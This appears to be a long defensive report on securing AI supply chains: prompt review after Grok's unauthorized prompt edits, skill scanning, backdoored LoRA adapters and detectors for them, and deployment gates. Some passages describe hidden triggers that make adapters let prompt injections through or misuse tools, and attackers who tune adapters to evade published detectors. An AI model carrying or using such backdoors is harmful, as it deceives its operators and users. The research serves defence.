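In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it. It did so in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service (Newsday, 2025). VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's explanation that somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the person who made it got around xAI's review process for prompt changes.

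xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could see every change, add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The second measure addresses the cause most directly. The company never named the person or explained how they avoided the review, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new checks would have stopped them. It was also the second such incident that year. In February, according to Newsday, a co-founder of xAI blamed an employee for changing Grok's instructions without asking anyone, after users found that the chatbot had orders to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

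The published prompts soon proved incomplete. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic replies, some with Nazi references. xAI traced them to a July 7 update to code that ran before the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company also blamed a line in the system prompt. Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that he could not find that line in the published history. xAI updated the history by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates. A team has the same problem if it reviews one copy of a prompt but runs another.

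Even so, xAI disclosed more than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited it with regularly publishing the full prompts for its Grok products and found no such disclosure for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

A change can also pass review and still do damage. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, asking for shorter final answers and less text between steps. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company then investigated user complaints by running a broader set of tests and removing the prompt's lines one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop in quality for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It now runs a broad set of tests on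 each model for every change to that prompt and has promised to release riskier changes gradually.

Reading would not have caught this mistake, because the instruction looked reasonable. The shop therefore has to read each change to understand its intent, then test how it affects the model's behavior.

### NVIDIA's sequence for agent skills

A skill needs more review than a prompt because it often includes programs and because the agent may act on its instructions with the user's permissions. NVIDIA has published a procedure for skills that it releases under its own name. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out these steps:

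| Step | What it checks | What a customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, including NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Risky instructions and code, licenses, personal information | A scan report |
| Comparison with the catalog | Whether another skill already does the same job | A report on overlaps |
| Trial by agents in a sandbox, with and without the skill | Whether the skill improves the agent's work | Scores for both conditions |
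| Skill card | The purpose, owner, license, limits and known risks | The card |
| Signature over the whole folder | Whether anyone changed the folder after review | An OMS signature |

The author has to fix any high-risk finding from the scan or write down why it is acceptable. The trial is the most unusual step. A harmless skill can still make an agent worse, and NVIDIA considers such a skill unready regardless of its security results.

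NVIDIA also lists questions for the reviewer, including whether the description matches what the scripts do and whether the skill asks only for the permissions it needs. These questions require judgment, and they are well suited to reviewing skills like the malicious ones on ClawHub, since a weather tool, for example, has no need to read stored credentials.

The signature comes last so that it covers exactly the folder the reviewers approved. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, verification also fails by default if somebody has added a file, which checking only the files listed in the manifest would miss. As with NVIDIA's models, customers download the certificate from the same place as the skills, so they should confirm it separately.

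The scan creates a lot of work for whoever reads the results. In November 2026, the small firm Workloft ran SkillSpector, without its optional language model, over 107 skills, plugins and sets of settings. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, report 276 findings rated high or critical. They read every one and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate, including those about two older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms, and some of the flagged files were defenses that quoted the attacks they were meant to stop. The firm also planted ten malicious skills, and the scanner blocked nine. Ten homemade examples are weak evidence of how well the scanner would catch real attacks, but the false alarms came from files the firm really used.

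Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that a review at installation does not cover material a skill fetches later, as the money-radar skill did. A reviewer who finds an instruction to fetch further instructions should therefore refuse the skill or copy the fetched text into the skill's folder, where a digest will cover it.

### What OpenClaw's scan data can establish

ClawHub, the skill registry that attackers flooded in early 2026, has since adopted NVIDIA's skill cards and its scanner, SkillSpector. According to OpenClaw, which runs the registry, three scanners examine every new version of a skill. VirusTotal looks for known malware, static analysis uses fixed rules to find dangerous patterns in code and text, and SkillSpector looks for risks in what the skill tells an agent to do. A language model named ClawScan then uses the results to label the skill clean, suspicious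 or malicious.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 67,453 skills as of May 31, 2026. Its authors work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA. The table shows how many skills each scanner flagged within each ClawScan label.

| ClawScan's label | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 1,847 (4%) | 1,355 (3%) | 13,633 (33%) | 26,470 (63%) |
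| Suspicious | 25,504 | 3,228 (13%) | 3,053 (12%) | 19,209 (75%) | 5,333 (21%) |
| Malicious | 206 | 150 (73%) | 26 (13%) | 14 (7%) | 50 (24%) |

The bottom row's 73% for VirusTotal and 7% for SkillSpector are shares of the skills that ClawScan labeled malicious, and ClawScan had all three scanners' results when it chose the label. They are therefore not reliable detection rates. If the language model tends to follow VirusTotal, then VirusTotal will agree with the label whether or not it was right. The row also omits malicious skills that ClawScan and all three scanners missed. If there were 100 of them among the skills labeled clean, VirusTotal's true share would be 150 of 306, or 49%.

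The comparison is therefore partly circular, but ClawScan did not always follow the scanners. It labeled 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged, using evidence such as the publisher's history, and it labeled 1,847 skills clean despite a warning from VirusTotal. Koc and colleagues call the labels a "silver standard" and warn against treating them as the truth. They also raise a second circularity problem, since SkillSpector and ClawScan both rely on language models and may share the same blind spots. The dataset includes skills that people have confirmed as malicious, but the team has not yet released those human labels, which would make a much fairer test.

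SkillSpector's 7% may be too low because Koc and colleagues counted a missing or failed scan as "not flagged." The dataset had no usable SkillSpector result for 1,247 skills, which may include some of the 192 malicious skills that SkillSpector supposedly missed. The label "malicious" is also broader than it sounds. One skill received it for openly helping users get past websites' defenses against bots, which breaks ClawHub's rules but may not harm the person who installs it.

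The figures on disagreement between scanners are more reliable because they do not depend on the labels. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, all three flagged only 468. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that either flagged. The overlap is low partly because the scanners flagged very different numbers of skills. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, more than six times as many as VirusTotal, so their overlap could not have exceeded 16% even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal did. It flagged 63% of the skills VirusTotal flagged, not far above its 49% overall rate, so the two scanners' results are only weakly related.

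Skill scanners can disagree because they look for different things. SkillSpector gave its top risk score, 100, to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files. The skill describes this openly, and ClawScan labeled it clean. The score reflects how much access the skill has, and a user who wants the notes copied may be happy to allow it. OpenClaw shows SkillSpector's findings as advice and does not block a skill because of them alone.

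A VirusTotal warning gives an operator good reason to stop and investigate, a SkillSpector warning provides a list of things to read, and the absence of warnings from both proves little. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* packages the same combination of scanners and judge as a program anyone can run, so the shop could also use it on skills from other registries. When Koc and colleagues wrote their paper, ClawHub had proposed signing skills but had not started doing so.

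### Reviewing the support assistant's three profiles

The shop should begin with the chat template, because every test of the system prompt or the skill passes through it and a bad template would spoil the results. It is also the quickest of the three to deal with. The shop should convert the laboratory's signed model itself, so that it can use the laboratory's template and discard the outside account's. It should still compare the template inside the finished file with the laboratory's, because even Qwen's own conversion differed from its source. Someone should then run a few sample conversations, including an order lookup, and read the exact text that reaches the model.

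The skill comes next and deserves the most time, because malicious skills have been far more common on public registries than malicious templates. A programmer should read the instructions and the script before any agent loads them, and list every file, command and outside address they use. Looking up an order requires little more than access to the order database, so if the script also contacts a server that the shop does not recognize, the publisher needs to explain why. A scan afterwards is a useful second check, mainly for known malware. Once the skill passes, the shop can give it read-only access to orders and include it in the folder that the shop signs.

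The system prompt comes last because the shop wrote it and because its effect depends on all the other parts, which need to be settled first. Version 14 needs one full reading, preferably by someone who did not write it. After that, each change needs a second person's approval and a new run of the shop's 500 test prompts. The server should accept only the approved version. Anthropic's experience suggests adding longer, harder tasks to the tests and trying each change on a small share of customers before everyone gets it.

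A reviewer should then read the system prompt and the skill together, because instructions that pass review separately can still conflict. For example, the prompt might forbid the assistant to promise refunds while the skill's instructions tell it to do whatever it takes to satisfy a customer whose order is late. If the two were only reviewed separately, the conflict would be noticed only when a customer complained.

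## Testing adapters for hidden behavior

Reading the contractor's adapter will not reveal a backdoor, and the shop's 500 test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so researchers have built tests for hidden behavior in adapters. These tests are very accurate on backdoors like the ones their designers trained, but often much less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

### Backdoored adapters that do their job well

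*The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) showed that an adapter can hide a backdoor and still do its advertised task as well as a harmless one. The experiments used models of up to 33 billion weights. The backdoored adapters matched harmless ones on truthfulness, and GPT-4 and human judges rated their answers about as good or better. In one experiment, a medical adapter recommended a drug the researchers had chosen more than 92.5% of the time when the trigger was present. In another, an adapter made an AI agent misuse its tools.

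The team also tried three defenses: analyzing the weights, scanning for suspicious prompts and retraining the model. None was fully effective. They reported the work to Hugging Face and, on its advice, searched a vulnerability-reporting platform, where they found no backdoored adapters.

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studied how backdoors spread when people share and combine adapters. According to *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), *LoRATK* found that a backdoor can survive when someone combines the infected adapter with a harmless one. Sun and colleagues also put backdoors into adapters for an image classifier and for a model that handles both images and text, so the problem is not limited to chatbots.

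### Recall, false positives and AUC

Recall is the share of backdoored adapters that a test flags. If a test flags 25 of 30 backdoored adapters, its recall is 83%. The false positive rate is the share of clean adapters that the test flags by mistake.

Most tests give each adapter a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean adapters. AUC (area under the curve) evaluates a test without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives an AUC of 1.

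For example, suppose two clean adapters score 1 and 3, and two backdoored ones score 2 and 4. The backdoored adapter scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean adapter, so the AUC is 0.75. A threshold of 1.5 would catch both backdoors but flag one clean adapter, while a threshold of 3.5 would flag no clean adapters but miss one backdoor.

### Running the adapter on many phrases

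One way to look for a backdoor is to run the adapter on many inputs and check whether any of them makes it behave suspiciously. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) tested this on adapters for the version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. The adapters labeled messages as either harmless or prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack an AI system by slipping instructions into its input. The backdoored adapters labeled an injection harmless if a certain phrase came before it. They labeled about 95% of ordinary test messages correctly, much like the clean adapters, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

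In the phrase test, the defender does not know the trigger. The defender puts each of 21 candidate phrases in front of messages that the adapter should flag, and records the share that the adapter lets through. The defender then computes the average share over all the phrases, and the gap between the most effective phrase's share and that average. A high average means that many phrases work, and a large gap means that one phrase works unusually well. These are Lelle's results for three of the adapters, with the real trigger among the 21 phrases.

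| Adapter | Messages let through, most effective phrase | Messages let through, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| Backdoor that works about half the time | 53% | 9% | 44 points |
| Backdoor that always works | 100% | 30% | 70 points |

A real defender would rarely have the trigger on the list, so Lelle repeated the test without the trigger, and then without any similar phrases either. The test covered 34 adapters, 30 backdoored and four clean. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score of any clean adapter, so there were no false positives.

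| Phrases used | AUC | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, with similar phrases but not the trigger | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, with nothing similar to the trigger | 0.91 using the gap, 0.93 using the average | 25 (83%) using the gap, 26 (87%) using the average |

The second row is as good as the first because the backdoor depended mainly on one distinctive word in the trigger. Other phrases containing that word also set it off, while phrases with the same structure but a different word mostly did not. A tester therefore needs to guess something close to the trigger, but not the exact phrase.

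Every backdoor missed in the third row was of a weak kind that worked, on average, between a third and a little over half of the time. That weakness gives the shop little protection, because a customer whose trick fails once can send the message again.

The test nearly failed when Lelle trained three adapters with a different trigger, a longer phrase made mostly of common words, which worked 67% to 90% of the time. When the list contained nothing similar to the trigger, the gaps for the three backdoored adapters were between 1.9 and 3.1 points and the gap for a clean adapter was 2.9, so the gap could not distinguish backdoored adapters from the clean one. The average did a little better, flagging two of the three backdoored adapters, with the third right at the threshold. This time the model had learned the phrase as a whole, so unrelated phrases had almost no effect.

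The test carried over to other base models. With the same thresholds, it flagged all six backdoored adapters for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and all three for a small Llama model, and it passed the one clean adapter for each. But in the Llama model, the backdoor depended on a different, much more common word in the same trigger. A list of phrases that works well for one base model may therefore miss backdoors in adapters for another. Lelle cannot yet explain why the word differed between the two models.

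The shop can adapt this method to refunds. It already has 100 refund requests that the assistant should refuse, and putting 20 phrases in front of each makes 2,000 short runs. The phrases should include text that could plausibly appear in a doctored support ticket, such as courier names, order codes and unusual greetings. The shop should run the adapter on its own 4-bit copy, since quantization can change behavior, and then run the same prompts without the adapter. If a phrase leads to refunds in both cases, the adapter is probably not the cause.

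### Examining the weights without running the model

Another approach is to look for statistical traces of hidden behavior in the adapter's file. A program can compute the size of the correction BA for each matrix and summarize the results. This doesn't require guessing a trigger, and a registry could check thousands of adapters without running any of them.

Lelle's best statistic measured how much those sizes varied across the 196 matrices that each adapter changed. On the small Qwen model, every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one, for an AUC of 1.00. The calculation took less than a second on an ordinary processor and detected all the adapters that the phrase test had missed. But the lowest backdoored score was only about 1% above the highest clean score.

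The same statistic had an AUC of 0.65 on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Pairing each of the four clean adapters with each of the 19 backdoored ones gives 76 pairs, and the backdoored adapter scored higher in only 49 of them. No other statistic had an AUC above 0.70. On this larger model, changing the random numbers that training starts from changed the score more than the poisoned data did. Testing more clean adapters would not fix this, because it would only show more of the same variation.

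On the small Llama model, the statistic was again close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.56, but four others had a perfect AUC. The perfect scores are weak evidence because there were only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A meaningless statistic would separate two groups of three perfectly, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten. With 19 candidate statistics, one or more could easily get a perfect score by luck.

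The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The settings file gives the rank, so an operator can easily set a separate threshold for each rank.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examined the shape of each correction as well as its size. A correction of rank r combines r separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The strongest direction holds half of the total strength if the values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, but only a quarter if they are 2, 2, 2 and 2. The researchers expected a backdoor to concentrate the strength in fewer directions, because it teaches the model a simple link between a trigger and a response.

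The researchers computed five statistics for each of four matrices, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. They then fitted a simple statistical classifier for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per family. The classifiers made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters per family.

This may not hold on a public registry. The new adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, and the clean ones were trained for tasks that were also in the training set. In the main experiments, the adapters changed only one layer of the model, whereas a typical public adapter changes many. Lelle also tested measures of concentration, most of which did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, and concluded that backdoors enlarge the corrections across many matrices without concentrating them. Each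 study may be accurate about the adapters its own researchers trained, but neither seems to have found a trace that all backdoors leave.

Sun and colleagues did more to find out where their detector fails. They built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained neural networks to tell them apart directly from the weights. When the test adapters had the same kind of backdoor as the training adapters, accuracy was 98% to 100%.

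They then trained a detector on one of four kinds of backdoor and tested it on each of the other three. Accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations, and guessing would get about 50%. The AUC in those 11 cases was between 0.66 and 0.97, so the detector often still gave backdoored adapters higher scores than clean ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. An operator without examples of the new backdoor would not know where to move it.

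Training on three kinds of backdoor, with a modified method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%, which suggests that a detector needs a varied training set. Variety in the adapters matters too. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. It rated every backdoored adapter as less suspicious than every clean one.

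| Test | What the operator needs | Best result | Weakest result or main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, phrases | A way to run the adapter, and a good list of phrases | 30 of 30 backdoors flagged, no false positives among four clean adapters | Almost no use on a second trigger |
| Lelle, weights | Clean adapters for the same base model and rank | AUC of 1.00 | AUC of 0.65 on a larger model |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | About 500 labeled adapters per model family | No errors on 100 adapters in each of three families | No test on unfamiliar kinds of backdoor |
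| Sun and colleagues | 100 or more labeled adapters per base model | 98% to 100% accuracy on familiar backdoors | 50% to 64% on most unfamiliar ones |

The phrase test is the only one of the four that the shop could use this week. The others require a collection of adapters for the shop's base model, some deliberately backdoored, and a small company is unlikely to build that collection to check one contractor's file.

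### What four clean adapters can show

A result of zero false positives sounds reassuring, but, as with the shop's 500 prompts, its value depends on the number of cases. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance that none of Lelle's four clean adapters sets off an alarm falls to 5% when

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

The result is therefore consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a test that flags up to about 53% of clean adapters.

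The threshold is another reason for caution, because it was set at the highest of the four clean scores, so none of the four could exceed it. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four and causing a false alarm. In the experiment with the second trigger, a clean adapter did exceed the original threshold of 2.5 points, with a gap of 3.1 on a longer list of phrases. Lelle acknowledges that the clean group is small and expects the thresholds to rise as it grows.

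The same formula gives an upper limit of about 6% on the false-alarm rate for the 50 clean adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested in each family. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team would need to test about 300 clean adapters with no false alarms. Those adapters would also have to resemble the ones operators download, which vary more in task, rank and training method than those in any of these experiments.

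### When few adapters are bad

If backdoors are rare, even a good test will flag mostly clean adapters. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 on a registry has a backdoor, and a test has 85% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If the registry runs the test on 100,000 adapters, it can expect to flag about 85 of the 100 adapters with backdoors and about 999 clean ones.

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
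| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 85 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,084 alarms, 85 (about 8%) are correct. The registry would have to investigate about 12 innocent publishers for each guilty one, and it would still miss 15 backdoors. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored adapters. There is no public report of an attacker using one, so the share could be far below one in 1,000, and the alarms would then be correct even less often.

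A second test can help a lot if its errors differ from the first test's. If the registry ran another test, equally good and completely independent, on the 1,084 flagged adapters, it would flag about 72 of the backdoored ones and 10 of the clean ones, so 88% of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, the registry would then miss 28 backdoors instead of 15. Real tests are unlikely to be completely independent, but there is some evidence that the phrase test and the weight test complement each other, since on the small Qwen model the weight test caught every adapter that the phrase test missed.

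The shop's position is different because it has only one adapter to judge and knows something about where it came from. If the contractor had recently reported a break-in, the shop might put the chance of a backdoor at one in ten, and an alarm from the same test would then be right about 90% of the time. Without such a reason for suspicion, the shop should respond to an alarm by asking questions and running more tests, but it would be unfair to accuse the contractor because of the alarm alone. A clean result would add little, since with a one in 1,000 chance of a backdoor, the adapter was very probably harmless before the test.

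### Checking each message while the assistant runs

An operator can screen the messages that reach a running adapter instead of judging the adapter in advance. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) does this by looking for the sudden spike that a trigger often causes in the numbers passing through a backdoored adapter. The program first runs 40 ordinary prompts and picks the 5% of the adapter's attachment points where these numbers vary least. It then measures the activity at those points for every incoming message, before the model answers, and rejects any message that causes an unusual spike.

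Obidov and Guo tried this on 75 backdoored adapters for five models. The check stopped 98.5% of the messages that contained a trigger and let through 96.6% of those that did not. An existing filter that uses only the wording of the message stopped 72% of the triggers. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check took about 30 milliseconds, which a customer would not notice.

For a business, the 3.4% of clean messages that the program rejected is harder to accept. If the shop gets 1,000 harmless messages a day, the assistant would refuse about 34 of them. The researchers had set the threshold so that, if the scores followed a bell curve, only about one clean message in 1,000 would exceed it. The rate was about 34 times as high, perhaps partly because the test messages differed from the 40 ordinary prompts. The shop could probably do better by calibrating the program on its own old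 tickets, and it could send suspicious messages to a person instead of refusing them.

The method requires access to the adapter's weights. The shop has this access because it hosts its own model, but a customer of someone else's hosted model could not use the method. The adapter must also be separate from the base model, so the method would not work after the two are merged. This gives the shop a reason to keep them separate, even though merging can make a server simpler to run.

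### Repairing a suspect adapter

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch meant to make a suspect adapter safe without determining whether it has a backdoor. It targets backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Harmful and harmless requests produce different patterns of numbers inside a model, and the difference is called the refusal direction. In the experiments, backdoored adapters moved this direction further from the base model's original than a clean adapter did. The patch pushes the model's internal numbers back toward the original while the model writes its answers, and leaves the files unchanged.

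Across three models and five kinds of backdoor, the patch cut the triggers' average success rate from 74–78% to 39–50%. Accuracy on math problems, the task the adapters were trained for, fell by 1.4 to 2.3 points. The patch worked better than the three other repairs that Huo and colleagues tried, which made little difference, but it is still far too weak for a shop to rely on. If a trigger works 40% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 78% chance of succeeding within three attempts. The patch would also probably do little about a refund backdoor, because it restores a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a refund request is not harmful in that sense.

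Retraining the adapter on clean examples is an older repair, and studies of it conflict. In experiments by Huo and colleagues, it left the triggers about as effective as before. Obidov and Guo found that it cut the triggers' average success rate from 97% to 9%, but with serious side effects. On a Llama 3 model, the retrained version complied with 52% of harmful requests that contained no trigger, up from 3%. Sun and colleagues had their best result with fine-mixing, which blends in weights from the original model and then trains on clean data. It reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, but they tested it only on adapters for classifying movie reviews.

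A repaired adapter also needs a new evaluation, so the shop would have to run its 500 prompts and its phrase test again. For a small adapter, it would often be simpler to train a new one on checked tickets.

### Attackers who know the test

Attackers can learn from a published detector what to avoid. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving a simulated attacker the training data and settings they had used for their detector, so that the attacker could build a copy and adjust an adapter until it passed. These deliberate changes to the weights evaded the real detector in up to 100% of cases, while random changes never did.

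The researchers argue that this has a serious drawback for the attacker, because the adjusted adapters work less well. That is true at the extreme, where the backdoors in adapters that always passed worked less than half the time. But in a milder case they report, the adjusted adapters passed 65% of the time, kept their normal accuracy of 97%, and had backdoors that still worked 79% of the time. An attacker who could publish several adapters would probably find that acceptable.

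The attacker in this experiment was unusually well informed. An operator or registry that trains its own detector on a private collection of adapters would make the copying harder, though the experiment does not show by how much. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker does not adapt to their test, and they call robustness against adaptive attackers an open problem. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that attackers might design backdoors with their method in mind. The detection rates in all these studies are therefore best read as rates against attackers who are not trying to avoid that particular test.

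### Adapters that pass separately

Some operators load two adapters on one base model, perhaps one for the company's tone and one for its products. In the simplest arrangement, each matrix becomes

W' = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Testing the adapters separately means testing W + B₁A₁ and then W + B₂A₂, but customers will use W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Although the corrections are added together, their effects on the model's behavior do not simply add up, because each layer transforms the previous layer's output nonlinearly. Two adapters that each pass could therefore cause misbehavior when combined, by accident or by design.

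Testing every combination of adapters becomes impractical as their number grows. Ten adapters make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. An operator can avoid most of this work by allowing only the few combinations it needs and running the full set of tests on each one. A weight test can also help, because a program can add the corrections from two adapters, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, and examine the sum as a single adapter. The sum's rank can be as high as the two ranks added together, so a threshold set for either adapter alone would be wrong.

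### What the 2022 proof assumes

Better tests may raise the detection rates, but there is a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test. This does not show that looking for backdoors is hopeless, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. The paper's two main results rest on different assumptions.

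One result shows that an attacker who controls the whole model can plant a backdoor in any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. A tester who can only send inputs and see the answers cannot, in any feasible amount of computing time, find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as anyone who relies on a signed model file already does. The result does not guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who examined the weights.

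The other result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain simple networks, which have a single hidden layer with random weights and are trained only in the part after that layer. It also assumes that no efficient program can solve a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The paper has a similar result for a second kind of simple network, based on the difficulty of a different problem.

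Neither result is about LoRA adapters. An attacker who controls a whole model can add new parts to it, while an adapter can only make low-rank changes to existing matrices. The proof doesn't show whether such changes are enough to create a backdoor of this kind. It rules out a scanner that can guarantee, from queries alone, that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. It doesn't imply that ordinary backdoors are hard to find, and the phrase test found many of them.

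The second result also matters for provenance, the main alternative to detection. In that proof, the attacker uses the agreed training data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. A build record that correctly listed the data and the script would not reveal the tampering. The record for the shop's adapter also lists a random seed, 42, but this helps only if the training platform confirms that the job used it. If the shop trains the adapter itself, it can choose its own random numbers.

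## Admitting, refusing and withdrawing modules at deployment

No test can guarantee that the contractor's adapter is harmless, so the shop has to decide whether to admit it on incomplete evidence. Companies can make that decision at a gate, the point in a deployment process where fixed rules determine whether a module is admitted. The same rules apply to every module, whoever is on duty.

Programmers rarely run such checks on their own. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* analyzed Python code from 817 public projects that used models flagged by the scanning company Protect AI. None of the recurring patterns in that code included checking the model's origin or making the model safe. Some projects had switched on the option that lets a repository run its own code. The study covered only recurring patterns, so it could have missed a few careful teams.

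### What a gate asks for

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model, adapter and dataset must pass before it enters a trusted system. The four-page position paper describes a design and a plan for testing it, but has no measured results.

The gate requires training claims and release claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs of the training run. Release claims cover the file's digest and format, any custom code, the results of scans and basic tests, and the permissions the module needs. Suppliers sign the training claims as in-toto statements and put the release claims in a CycloneDX list.

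The gate checks the file's format, verifies any signatures and build records, and scans for malicious code. It can also use sandbox reports, such as a report that the module unexpectedly tried to contact an outside server. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the module and records the reasons. Quarantine keeps the module out of the trusted system while a person looks for missing evidence.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what would fix the problem, such as repackaging it in a safer format or supplying a signature. If the model starts unexpected programs in a sandbox trial, the gate can block it.

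The design assumes that many modules will arrive without trustworthy records, which is realistic because few publishers sign anything. A strict gate could therefore quarantine most of the modules a company downloads. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the delay, the false alarms on clean files and the share of quarantine records that contain useful advice. These measurements will matter because staff who face hundreds of held files will start approving them without reading them.

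Their planned measure of coverage is less convincing because it counts the share of attack steps at which at least one rule reacts, and a rule can react without stopping the attack. They acknowledge that subtle backdoors may need separate tests, which have their own error rates.

### The shop's modules at the gate

Suppose the shop has made its own 4-bit copy of the laboratory's model and has also kept the outside account's copy for comparison. Three of the decisions might go like this:

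| Module | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own 4-bit copy | The laboratory's signature was valid before conversion, the chat template matches the laboratory's, and the copy passed the 500 test prompts | Allow |
| The contractor's adapter | The signature is valid, but the training record lists a ticket file with a different digest from the one the shop sent | Quarantine |
| The outside account's 4-bit copy | There is no signature, and its template adds an instruction when a customer uses certain words | Block |

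The adapter's problem may have an innocent explanation, such as the removal of customers' names. If so, the shop can compare the cleaned tickets with its own, run the phrase test and then admit the adapter. If the contractor can't explain the difference, the shop should train its own adapter. The shop blocks the outside copy immediately because no document would make that template acceptable.

The shop could admit the agent skill with conditions. Tan and colleagues want modules to run with only the permissions they need, limited access to files and the network, and central logging, so that wrongly admitting a module does less damage. If the shop's skill, limited to reading orders, later tried to fetch instructions from an outside site, as money-radar did, the connection would fail.

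### Where the check has to sit

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads the model to a registry, selects it for deployment or uses it as an input to another model. But the server may download the files again each time it starts, and a check on an earlier copy does not cover the new download.

Many companies run their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across a group of machines. Kubernetes can call an admission tool, which inspects each request to start a program and can refuse it. These tools work well for container images, the standard packages for server software, because the request can identify the image by its digest.

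In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that this protection often doesn't extend to models on KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes. KServe usually starts a storage initializer, which downloads the model from online storage or a registry and exits before the model server starts. An admission tool can check the model's address in the request, but it finishes before the files arrive.

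The study compared four ways of delivering a model and timed three of them with a 140 GB file, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights.

| How the model arrives | Can an admission tool verify it? | First start | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a container image, in a helper program beside the server | Yes | 77 minutes | 16 seconds |
| As a container image, attached to the server as a read-only folder | Yes | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |
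| As a container image that the storage initializer downloads | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| As ordinary files that the storage initializer downloads | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

Packaging a model as a container image isn't enough, as the third row shows. In the first two rows, Kubernetes itself fetches the image, so the digest in the request determines which bytes arrive. In the third, KServe's own program fetches it after the admission tool has approved the request. Even the read-only folder needs setup, because current admission tools check its image reference only when configured to.

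Later starts are much faster with the first two methods because the machine keeps a copy of the image. Ordinary files have to be downloaded again for every new server.

A company that serves ordinary files should therefore put the check in the storage initializer, the one part of KServe that handles every downloaded byte. A possible objection is that checking would slow down a step that already takes most of an hour. The study found that this depends on when the program computes the digest:

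| File size | Download alone | Digest computed during the download | Digest computed in a separate pass afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190 seconds | Under 0.1% longer | 7% longer |
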